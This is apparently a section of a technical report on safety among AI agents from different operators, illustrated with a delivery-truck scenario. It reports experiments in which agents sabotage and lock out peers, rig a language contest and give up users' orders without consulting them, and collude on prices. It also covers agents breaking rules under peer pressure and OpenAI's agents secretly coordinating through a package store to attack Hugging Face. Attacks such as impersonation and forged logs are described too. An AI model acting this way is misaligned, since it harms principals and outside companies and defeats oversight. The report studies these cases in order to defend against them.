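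Larger groups did worse in a small test on 46 tasks, where success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than most, so the decline matters more than the success rates themselves. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds its own feature that must also pass. If each agent had kept the success rate implied by the two-agent result (the square root of 0.686, or 83%), groups of three would have succeeded 57% of the time and groups of four 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

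Newer models do better, at least on some tasks where the agents have no reason to want each other to fail. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by simulated robots, found that average success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game. Its older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes that nobody merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got their changes merged.

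### Three agents with incompatible orders

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the agents had such a reason. The researchers gave three copies of one model a virtual machine each (software that behaves like a separate computer). A fourth machine held a backend (the part of a service that runs on a server) written in Python. The researchers told each agent to rewrite the backend in a different programming language, but didn't tell the agents about each other. They watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

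Agents running on every model tested soon treated other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own harmful programs, sometimes as another agent's work.

The researchers sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest were still unsettled when time ran out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens fell into the second group. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their orders conflicted, removed their harmful programs, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

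The 98% figure reflects only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can take forceful action faster. If the purchasing agent locked the supplier out of the order record for an hour, an apology would not recover the orders the supplier lost.

The experimenters also created the conflict, so the results don't show how often agents receive incompatible orders in practice. Anthropic says real deployments inspired the experiment, so something similar has happened at least once. Every run used copies of a single model, and such copies tend to act alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. This similarity may help copies agree on a truce, or it may lead them all to attack at once. A group of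 models from different companies could do better or worse.

The agents also had more power than most companies would give a partner. One Mythos Preview agent had full administrative control and considered using it to cut off the others' access. In the truck dispute, the purchasing agent can overwrite a booking but can't disable the supplier's accounts, so it couldn't carry out the worst sabotage.

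Some of the truces had a drawback that the outcome figures don't show. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the backend run fastest. One agent, which had been assigned Rust, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour that language. The losing agents then handed over the backend and dropped the orders their users had given them. This is much safer than sabotage, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and their agents had agreed to this without consulting them. The retailer's agent could likewise give up the Friday truck under a rule that the sales agent had chosen to suit refrigerators, and the retailer might not find out until the next day.

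### How an outsider could start a conflict

An attacker could keep the televisions out of the sale by provoking a conflict between the two agents, without controlling either one. The attacker could forge a log entry that shows the sales agent deleting bookings, send the two agents contradictory requests, or pose as one company when writing to the other.

No research paper appears to have tested whether an outsider can set two operators' agents against each other in this way. The nearest example is in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents that had email, memory and control of their own virtual machines. In one case, someone who didn't own an agent planted text that led it to try to shut down other agents. This was a single incident in an exploratory study, and it turned one agent against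 others rather than two against each other. Several experiments do test parts of such an attack.

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) attacked teams of four agents that did simulated work in law, finance, healthcare, education and news. In their contradicting-agents attack, they altered the instructions of two agents with similar jobs so that they gave conflicting information. The attack succeeded in 4% to 44% of cases, depending on the model and how the team was organised. They ran 50 cases for each combination.

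The attack worked less often when a central agent directed the team. In the AutoGen framework, it succeeded in about 10% of cases with a central orchestrator and 23% when the agents took fixed turns, averaged over the models. In CrewAI, the averages were 21% and 33%. This fits the idea that a shared supervisor helps contain conflicts between agents, although the arrangements also differed in other ways.

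The success rates are rough because a language model judged each case, and it agreed with human labels less well for this attack than for the other five, with an F1 score of 75%. It could count a success only if the output was also harmful, so a conflict that only stopped the work didn't count. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old. The contradictions also came from corrupted agents within one system, which have more control than an outsider who only sends messages.

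*Impersonation.* The same researchers added a sentence to a user's request saying that the request came from an authority, such as an administrator. In the AutoGen arrangement where agents hand work to each other, this attack succeeded in 82% of cases on average. An attack in which one agent used only persuasive language failed in every setting they tried. False claims of authority may therefore be more dangerous than persuasion, and the purchasing agent should check the sender's key before it acts on an order from "the supplier's operations director".

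*False accusations.* An agent may also damage correct work when someone wrongly blames that work for a problem. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents either finished a task correctly or took over work that was already correct, and were then told that it had caused a later problem. They couldn't reach the systems containing the facts that would have settled the matter, as is often the case when another company holds them. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Of the 14 models tested, MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, damaging correct work in 60.06% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was sound. In one example, an agent recognised that removing a security certificate would cut off a website's encrypted connections, and removed it anyway.

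The study tested single agents, so it doesn't show how two would act in a conflict. It does suggest an easier attack, in which an outsider falsely tells the carrier's agent that the Friday booking has blocked another customer's loading bay, and the agent cancels the booking.

The evidence on false criticism of other agents is more reassuring. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) placed two colluding agents in a repeated game, where they praised each other, spread false criticism of honest players and never cooperated. Most of the models tested still did better than the colluders, because capable agents compared the public reports and discounted the invented ones. A purchasing agent that has only one forged log entry cannot make this comparison.

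### A worked illustration of when to lock out a peer

All the numbers in this illustration are invented. The purchasing agent has to decide whether to lock the sales agent out of the order record. Failing to stop a real attack costs 5, and locking out an honest peer costs 3. If *p* is the probability that the peer is hostile, leaving it connected has an expected cost of 5*p* and locking it out 3(1 − *p*). A lockout is the cheaper choice when

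5*p* > 3(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 3/8, or 37.5%.

Before anything happens, the purchasing agent puts the chance of hostility at 5%. Then the sales agent changes a booking. A hostile peer would interfere like this with probability 0.9, and an honest one with probability 0.3, since honest agents also get in each other's way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hostility becomes

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 14%,

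and the purchasing agent leaves its peer connected.

Suppose instead that no booking has changed and the probability of hostility is still 5%. An outsider then forges a log entry in which the sales agent appears to delete bookings in bulk. The purchasing agent assumes it would see such an entry with probability 0.9 if the peer were hostile but only 0.03 if it were honest. The probability of hostility rises to 61%, and the purchasing agent locks out a peer that has done nothing wrong. Each row of the table starts from the same 5%.

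| What the purchasing agent sees | Likelihood if hostile | Likelihood if honest | Probability of hostility | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changed booking | 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% | Leave connected |
| A forged entry, taken as genuine | 0.9 | 0.03 | 61% | Lock out |
| The same entry, allowing for forgery | 0.9 | 0.08 | 37% | Leave connected |
| Three changed bookings, treated as independent | 0.73 | 0.027 | 59% | Lock out |

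In the third row, the agent allows a further 5% chance that someone would forge an entry like this against an honest peer, which is enough to bring the probability just below the threshold. Signed logs would help more, because they could show that the entry didn't come from the supplier.

The failure in the last row can happen without an attacker. An agent that treats each changed booking as separate evidence will conclude after the third that its peer is hostile. But an honest agent with incompatible orders will change the booking every time, so all three changes may have a single innocent cause. A similar mistake may have contributed to the escalation in Anthropic's experiment, where agents kept undoing each other's work. The mistake also reinforces itself, because an agent that locks out its peer gives that peer strong evidence of hostility.

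The purchasing agent can avoid much of the loss with a third option, freezing the booking until a person looks at it. Suppose a freeze prevents the harm from an attack but causes a loss of 1 whoever is at fault. The expected loss is then lower than from doing nothing if 5*p* > 1, and lower than from a lockout if 3(1 − *p*) > 1. Freezing is therefore the best choice when the probability is between 20% and 67%, which includes the forged entry at 61%. The range shrinks if people respond slowly and the freeze causes a larger loss.

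### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies work only if the companies agree on them before a conflict starts.

| Remedy | A possible rule for the Friday truck | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared goals | Each agent states its load, its deadline and whether it can wait | A company may hide or misstate what it needs |
| Precedence rule | Goods already promised to a customer go first, then the earliest request | Agents can claim whatever ranks highest |
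| Reservation | An agent that asks for the truck can hold it for 30 minutes | An agent can hold trucks it will never use |
| Limits on retaliation | An agent may object to another company's booking but not cancel it | A real attack may continue for longer |
| Named arbiter | The carrier's dispatcher decides | The arbiter may be biased or act on false complaints |
| Stopping for a human | After two reversals, the booking freezes until staff respond | Work waits, and an attacker can trigger freezes |

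Declaring goals takes agents little effort, and the results on early planning in CooperBench support the practice. Khatua and colleagues also found that agents which avoided clashes named more files and line numbers in their messages. "Truck 14, Friday, 08:00 to 12:00" is therefore a better declaration than "we need transport soon". The retailer needn't reveal why it wants the truck. But when agents ignore what they are told, as they did in many of the failed runs, a declaration achieves little unless software checks the booking against it.

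Precedence rules and reservations can be built into that software. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as scheduling. Before work starts, a planner separates jobs whose declared scopes overlap, and it orders the results so that a change comes before any work that depends on it. *Claim Plane* (2026) checks each agent's declared changes before letting it write anything. A rule about who moves first would also have prevented the stalled bridge game. The rule should depend on facts that someone other than the claimant can check, such as the time a request reached the carrier's server. If loads marked "urgent" went first, agents would soon mark every load urgent. Locks and version checks on the order record can then enforce a reservation.

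Limits on retaliation reduce the damage when all other defenses have failed. A company can tell its agent never to disable a peer, but permissions are more reliable than instructions. If the purchasing agent lacks permission to delete the supplier's entries from the order record, it can't do so even when it has concluded from a forged log entry that the supplier is attacking. It can still protect the retailer by refusing to pay or freezing its own part of the order.

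An arbiter can settle conflicts between incompatible orders, which declarations and explanations can't do. The carrier is the obvious choice to arbitrate orders for its own trucks, but it has an interest in favoring the load that pays more. The contract should therefore fix the precedence rule that the carrier's dispatcher applies and let the other companies appeal to a person.

Agents can use false complaints to an arbiter to remove competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed in social media marketing, chatbot services and fishing. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report was enough to remove the accused. Half of the agents used a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, with no mention of reporting. In marketing and chatbot services, these agents filed false reports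 against competitors, and honest agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In fishing, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that took too many fish hurt everyone else.

The researchers then designed arbiters that track each agent's reliability over time and weigh each repeated false report more heavily. The best design removed half as many honest agents as the simple rule while catching the same share of bad ones. The simulation ran for many rounds, but three companies may have only a few disputes a year. The carrier's dispatcher can still record whose complaints turned out to be false and freeze a disputed booking before punishing anyone.

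Agents should stop for a human when an action is costly and hard to reverse. Mao and colleagues found that a gate in the harness, which acted on warning signs during a run, cut the harm from false accusations by 74%. The gate's signals came from their benchmark, so a company would have to find its own. In the truck example, a simple signal is the number of times two agents have reversed each other's changes to the same field. Only an authenticated party should be able to trigger a freeze, since otherwise an attacker could freeze every booking. The message to staff should name the party that triggered it.

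The retailer and the unknown courier have not agreed on rules or an arbiter. The retailer can still restrain its own agent, freeze its payment, call a person and use another courier.

For the three regular partners, the contract could let the carrier's server allocate trucks by reservation and a fixed precedence rule, forbid agents to cancel each other's bookings, and send repeated reversals to named staff. It should also say what agents may settle among themselves, such as agreeing to stop editing or swapping two trucks if both loads still arrive on time. A settlement that would stop a principal's order from being carried out should take effect only after that principal approves. The purchasing agent could then accept a pause on Friday morning, but someone at the retailer would have to decide whether the televisions can miss the sale.

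## Using shared records and resources safely

The purchasing agent and the sales agent could keep undoing each other's bookings because both could write to the same order record. Without that record, neither could have overwritten the other's bookings, but each would have found it harder to see that another load was already on the truck. Shared state shows agents what the others have committed to, but it also lets each agent affect all the others, including some that nobody meant to connect.

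### The same order with and without a common record

With a shared order record, the retailer can move a delivery from Friday to Monday by changing one entry. If the three companies dropped the record and let their agents communicate only by messages, each company would keep its own copy of the order. The retailer's agent would then have to tell the other two agents about the change, and if the message to the carrier were lost, a truck would still arrive on Friday.

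| Event | Messages only | Common order record |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wants to know whether a truck is free | It asks the carrier's agent and waits | It reads the booking |
| Two agents change the order at once | Their copies disagree until someone compares them | The later change may erase the earlier one |
| The supplier's agent picks up a thief's false address | The address reaches whichever agents it writes to | The address reaches every agent that reads the order |
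| The manufacturer removes the thief's text from its website | The sales agent stops picking it up, though recipients may remember it | The false entry stays until someone removes it |
| A new subcontractor joins | It knows only what others tell it | It may see old entries, including prices |

Messages also let the recipient refuse a change. The carrier's copy of the order changes only if the carrier's software accepts the update, but an entry in the shared record takes effect as soon as another company writes it, unless the carrier adds its own check.

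Some evidence on the benefits comes from an experiment in which Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents shared a forum, where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. The group built on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. However, roughly half of the group's findings were outside the directories where the separate agents had to look. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum may therefore have helped less than the freedom to choose where to search. These agents also had one operator and a common goal, which makes cooperation easier than it would be among agents from three companies with different interests.

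### How one agent erases another's change

Two honest agents can lose an order change without either making an obvious mistake. Suppose the record shows 40 televisions for delivery on Friday, and every agent that edits the order saves the whole order, not just the part it changed.

1. At 10:00, the purchasing agent and the sales agent both read the order.
2. At 10:01, the purchasing agent raises the quantity to 60 and saves the order, which now shows 60 televisions on Friday.
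3. At 10:02, the sales agent moves the delivery to Monday and saves its own version, which still has the old quantity. The order now shows 40 televisions on Monday.

This is a *lost update*. The retailer's agent received confirmation that its change went through, but the supplier's agent never saw the change. People may not notice until the truck arrives 20 televisions short.

A shared record is more likely to change between an LLM agent's read and write than between an ordinary program's, because the agent usually takes longer. Suppose other agents change the record at random times, once every ten minutes on average. If a program takes 50 milliseconds between reading and writing, the chance of a change in between is about 1 in 12,000. If an LLM agent takes a minute, the chance is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 9.5%.

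A *version check* prevents the loss. The record has a version number that goes up by one with every change, and an agent must state which version it read when it saves. If both agents read version 7 and the purchasing agent saves first, its save creates version 8. The software then rejects the sales agent's save because version 7 is out of date. The sales agent has to read the order again and decide whether the supplier can deliver 60 televisions on Monday. If it instead resends its old text with the new version number, it still erases the retailer's change.

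The check has to cover everything the agent relied on. Suppose each field has its own version number. The booking agent sees an order for 40 televisions and switches to a smaller truck that holds exactly that many. At the same moment, the purchasing agent sees the larger truck and raises the quantity to 60. The agents changed different fields, so both changes pass, and 20 televisions don't fit. With a single version number for the whole order, the check would reject the second change. It would also reject some harmless changes, such as a corrected postcode submitted at the same time as a new phone number, but with only three companies writing to an order, there should be few extra retries.

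### Reserving a truck and waiting for one

Version checks work well when an agent can start again without losing much work. They are less suitable if the purchasing agent spends half an hour arranging a loading crew and then finds that the truck is no longer available. A reservation holds the truck while the agent makes arrangements, and a time limit frees it if the agent crashes or forgets to release it.

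The time limit can lead to a double booking. Suppose the purchasing agent reserves the truck for 30 minutes at 9:00, then waits for a manager's approval. The sales agent reserves the truck at 9:35, and the approval arrives at 9:40. If the carrier's server accepts a booking from any agent that once held a reservation, it will book the truck twice. To prevent this, the server should number each reservation, use its own clock to decide when one expires, and accept a booking only if it includes the current reservation's number. The purchasing agent's late booking then fails because its reservation expired at 9:30.

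Agents may overload a system if they have no orderly way to wait. In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs. If the next opening goes to whoever asks first, each agent has a reason to ask more often, but none gains an advantage when they all do.

The figures come from one run with Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic doesn't say how many runs there were. It also doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled, so the flood may have wasted requests without reducing the number of completed jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

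The carrier can avoid depending on that willingness. Its server could queue requests and notify the next agent when a truck becomes free, so agents gain nothing by asking repeatedly. It should also limit requests per company, since a limit per agent would reward companies for running more copies.

### Entries that are false

Version checks and reservations control when an agent may write, but they don't test whether what it writes is true. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent imagined that a contact list existed and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and had recently been corrupted. They all dropped their other work to try to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them there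 had never been a list.

Reid and colleagues don't name the original experiment, the number of agents or the models used. Their account shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. It also shows how writing down a mistake can make it more convincing. The agents could have questioned another agent's claim about a list, but once a file existed, they treated it as independent support for the claim.

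*Provenance fields* would have exposed the mistake to anyone who checked them. The empty file's fields would have shown that an agent created it that day at another agent's request, with no source for the contacts. Each entry in the order record should include the company and agent that wrote it, the time, and the documents or earlier entries it came from. The harness should fill these in where it can, because an agent that has misunderstood something may also give the wrong source. The harness can record which documents the agent opened but not which one influenced it, so it may have to list them all.

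*Entry ownership* limits the damage further by giving each field one company that may change it.

| Field | Who may change it | Useful provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and delivery address | Retailer | The employee or instruction behind the change |
| Stock and date ready | Supplier | The warehouse system and the time of the count |
| Truck and route | Carrier | The version of the address used for the route |
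| Delivery date | Any of the three may propose, and all must accept | Each company's signed acceptance |

Under these rules, the thief's delivery note could not have changed the address, because the carrier's software would read the address only from the retailer's field. Ownership also prevents most lost updates between companies, since only one company writes to each field. Ownership doesn't help if the owner is wrong, as when the supplier's agent reports stock that isn't there. Joint fields such as the delivery date still need version checks, and they are slower to change because every company has to respond.

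Reid and colleagues also recommend using fixed fields for handoffs between agents and mixing different models, which are less likely to make the same mistake. For example, a handoff could have a required field for each file's source. Mixing models is harder between companies, because the retailer can't choose the supplier's model.

### Undoing an entry and everything based on it

If the companies have no ownership rules and the thief's address stays in the record for a day, other entries will depend on it by the time someone discovers it.

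| Entry | Content | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Send the televisions to the returns depot | The manufacturer's website |
| 15 | Truck rerouted to the depot | 12 |
| 18 | Carrier's charge for the longer route | 15 |
| 19 | Warehouse loading slot given to another delivery | 15 |
| 20 | A new order for refrigerators | The retailer's stock system |

Correcting entry 12 does not stop the truck from going to the depot. The companies could restore the previous day's copy of the record, which Reid and colleagues suggest for recovering a long-running task. That would remove the false address and its consequences, but also the order for refrigerators, which was unrelated to the theft.

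If every entry lists what it is based on, software can start at 12 and follow the links forward to 15, then to 18 and 19, leaving 20 alone. The affected entries may need different fixes. The carrier can cancel its charge, but another truck may already be using the loading slot, so someone has to find another slot. If an entry is also based on a reliable source, its owner should work it out again from that source instead of deleting it.

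The companies should block the affected entries before they begin repairs. Otherwise the booking agent, which may still have the depot's address in memory, could write it back after the correction. The record's software can reject new entries that cite a withdrawn one, but this fails if the agent doesn't cite the source.

Rolling back only the shared record may also miss copies elsewhere, such as in the carrier's truck schedule or a summary in an agent's memory. Yang and colleagues identify recovery as one of the main difficulties in defending multi-agent systems, and note that how a system stores its state determines whether anyone can later trace or repair what agents derived from it. Each company should therefore keep the entry number with anything it copies, and the contract should require it to act when another company withdraws that entry.

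### Prices on a public board

Accurate entries in a shared record can cause harm too. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them.

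Matching prices don't prove collusion. In the textbook version of the game, competition pushes every seller's price down to cost, so honest rivals also end up charging the same. Stronger evidence would be prices that stayed well above the wholesale price, but Anthropic doesn't report this gap for the games without a private channel, and it doesn't say how many games it ran. Anthropic calls the result collusion, which is plausible given what the agents did when they could talk.

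A public board can discourage competition. In an invented example, three carriers each have a cost of $10 per load and charge $15. The retailer divides 30 loads equally among them, so each carrier makes a profit of 10 × $5 = $50. One carrier then lowers its price to $14.99.

- If the others can't see the new price before the retailer books, the cheaper carrier gets all 30 loads and earns 30 × $4.99 = $149.70.
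- If they see it on the board and match it at once, the carrier still gets 10 loads and earns $49.90, slightly less than before.

A carrier has no reason to cut its price if it expects rivals to match every cut. The retailer can restore the incentive by collecting sealed quotes and showing each carrier only its own, but carriers then have to trust the retailer to compare the quotes fairly. Where prices must be public, Reid and colleagues suggest that participants share monitoring data and watch for synchronised changes that may not be visible to any single company.

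### Copying colleagues who break a rule

Agents may also look to what other agents do to judge what they are allowed to do. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes a test at the security company Check Point. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read updates from ten teammates on a shared board. The researchers had scripted all of these updates.

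The agent broke the rule less often when its teammates argued for opening the folder. It broke the rule in 33% of runs without such arguments, 17% when a teammate asked for the file in return for an earlier favour, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, and 9% when they weighed the pros and cons.

By contrast, the agent broke the rule more often when teammates first promised to obey it and later reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. They didn't ask the agent to do the same. In the main experiment, the violation rate was 44% when no teammate changed its mind, 74% when four did, and 98% when eight did. In more than 400 violations after such reversals, the agent never mentioned a teammate as its reason, and about nine times in ten it gave no reason.

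The steady rise makes a real effect likely for this agent, but the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Laurmaa doesn't name the model, and the researchers had adjusted the scenario so that the agent would start undecided, which leaves the most room for influence. When the agent explained itself, it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted. It may have treated the reversals as confirmation of that message, which would be a factual mistake more than conformity. Check Point also sells software to control agents, and Laurmaa recommends it.

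In the order case, an attacker could claim in several entries, posted under different names, that carriers no longer wait for the retailer's approval. The record should count such entries by company, as the delivery marketplace did with votes. A permission that the booking agent can't override is still the better safeguard. Laurmaa also advises keeping the messages that an agent read before each action, since the agent's own explanation may omit what influenced it.

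### How a software store became a message board

Agents can create shared state in places where their operator believes there is none. In 2026, OpenAI ran training and tests in which it wanted most agents to work alone, many of them without internet access. To let them install software, it hosted a package store called Artifactory inside its research network and gave them a shared login. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store on 12 May, asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. The shared login already allowed them to write to the store, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

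OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that such exchanges often began with an agent saving notes for itself. Another agent would find the notes, realise it was not alone, and use the same place to communicate. OpenAI had also trained some models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and believes they carried this habit over to settings without the tool.

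In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to break into a program through one particular flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some of the test's 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

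OpenAI operated all of these agents, and the victim was another company that had no part in the test. The incident shows what shared state can do among one operator's agents and how the harm can reach an outside company. It isn't a case of two companies' agents interacting.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Most already had the answers, but they had read the paper behind the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist, as with the imaginary contact list.

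The board also let work continue after the agent that started it was gone. The agent that set up the main board later passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which then directed many others. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

The agents invented rules for sharing resources, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. These rules worked only when other agents chose to follow them. One agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and kept writing to a dataset they were both using, which blocked the first agent's work. A server that enforced reservations would not have depended on the second agent's cooperation.

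| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw both |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the board | The responders knew, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use brought down the store, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, but the leaders in charge didn't grasp the importance of the board |
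| 7–8 July | The tests resumed, and agents created a new board | OpenAI reports no alert about it |
| 10–13 July | An agent shared Hugging Face logins it had found online, and the attack followed | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the incident | The public knew of the attack but not of OpenAI's role |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack |
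| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | Responders knew of unusual activity in the store |
| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen logins and found a match | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its first statement | The public |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the main attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs like this one, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI is the only source for when its staff knew what, because METR had agreed not to examine the company's response.

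METR's counts also have limits. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. There was so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says the agents doing the analysis made errors, some of which it probably missed.

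The board clearly helped agents share information, but how much it changed what they were willing to do is less certain. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cautions that agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore comes from a group more inclined to break rules than the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched. Check Point's experiment avoided this problem by varying only the teammates' conduct, but its scenario was much simpler.

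Anderson also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests. An operator should therefore assume that agents can leave messages in any place where one can write and another can read, whatever its purpose. When OpenAI rebuilt its store in early July, it removed the shared login from new work and restricted what agents could request, but they found another way to write. After the attack, OpenAI removed the store from that research environment.

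The carrier faces a milder version of the same choice if it also works for the retailer's competitors. It could keep all its customers' orders in one record and hide each customer's entries from the others, or it could give every customer a separate record. Separate records take more work, and the carrier needs another way to see its total bookings. But with separate records, a mistake in hiding entries can't expose the retailer's orders to a competitor, and the competitor's agent has no shared record in which to leave a message for the retailer's agent. The carrier should also check whether its customers' agents still share anything else, such as a folder for delivery photographs that they can all write to.

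## Logging and monitoring across operators

The carrier can keep each customer's orders in separate records, but its customers still can't see what it does with their data. Suppose the supplier ships some orders straight to the retailer's customers and gives the carrier their home addresses. The supplier's log ends when the addresses leave its systems, so the supplier needs evidence from the carrier's side to learn whether the carrier used them properly.

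### What each operator can see

A2A lets companies delegate work without exposing how their agents are built. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, point out that this privacy also makes it harder to find errors, verify results and assign liability. They expect companies to need better records than A2A alone guarantees.

The supplier can log its own agent's actions and every message exchanged with the carrier, but it can't see whether the carrier's agent copies the addresses into another database or passes them to a third company.

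Even perfect monitoring of the supplier's systems would not detect the carrier using the addresses for advertising, because nothing in those systems would change. Such monitoring also could not establish who was responsible. A signature can show that a message came from the carrier, but not whether an employee ordered the misuse, the agent made a mistake or an attacker had taken over the agent. Reid and colleagues call the chain of attribution broken when nobody can join the records on the two sides of a boundary.

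The third claim is that a penalty in the contract would deter misuse. If misuse earns the carrier *G*, the penalty is *F*, and the supplier has a probability *q* of detecting the misuse and proving who did it, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if *qF* > *G*. With a gain of $5,000 and a penalty of $50,000, *q* must exceed 10%. If the supplier has only its own log, *q* may be close to zero, and then no realistic penalty is large enough.

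### The fields of a joint trace

A joint trace links entries from several companies' logs into one history. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping these traces coherent across organisations. The retailer, the supplier and the carrier have no common orchestration layer, so their contract has to specify who joins the entries and require all three to log the same fields.

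| Field | Example from the supplier's log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | Release 7731, with the number of the entry that led to it | Nobody can match the supplier's entry to the carrier's |
| Origin | The retailer's orders, by way of the supplier's sales agent | The carrier may take the addresses for its own data |
| Authority | For delivery only | Nobody can tell whether a later use is allowed |
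| Time | 2 March, 14:05 UTC | The companies may disagree about what happened first |
| Action | Sent 400 addresses to the carrier's booking agent | "Sent a message" could describe almost anything |
| Signature | Made with the supplier's private key | The supplier can deny the entry, or someone can alter it |

When an agent acts under a signed grant, the authority field can hold the grant's number. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents of different organisations, logs the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs. It does not log a task identifier or the authority for the action, so an auditor would have to match two companies' entries by other means.

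A log's action field needs enough detail to show the action's effect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that a September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, requires logs to record the requested action but not details such as its recipient. "Sent 400 addresses" could then mean that the addresses went to a driver or to an advertising company.

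The companies can log a hash of each address instead of the address itself. But anyone with a list of local addresses could hash each one and look for a match, so the software should add a secret random value before hashing.

Timestamps can put events in the wrong order, because clocks differ and a dishonest operator can backdate an entry. If each entry includes a reference to the entry that caused it, investigators can order events without relying on clocks. This is uncommon even in research. Of the 20 security evaluations Yang and colleagues found that used full execution traces, only one explicitly reported which events depended on which.

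### Why a valid log can be incomplete

ATI protects its log with a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone changes an entry or deletes one from the middle, the hashes no longer match. The organisation also signs each entry. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), such protection can prevent anyone from later denying that a logged action occurred, what its inputs and outputs were, or where it came in the sequence.

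All of this applies only to logged actions. Reid and colleagues note that a signature proves only that the signer has committed to the record, not that the action happened. A company that holds its own signing key could also rewrite the whole chain, unless another party already holds a copy of the chain's latest hash.

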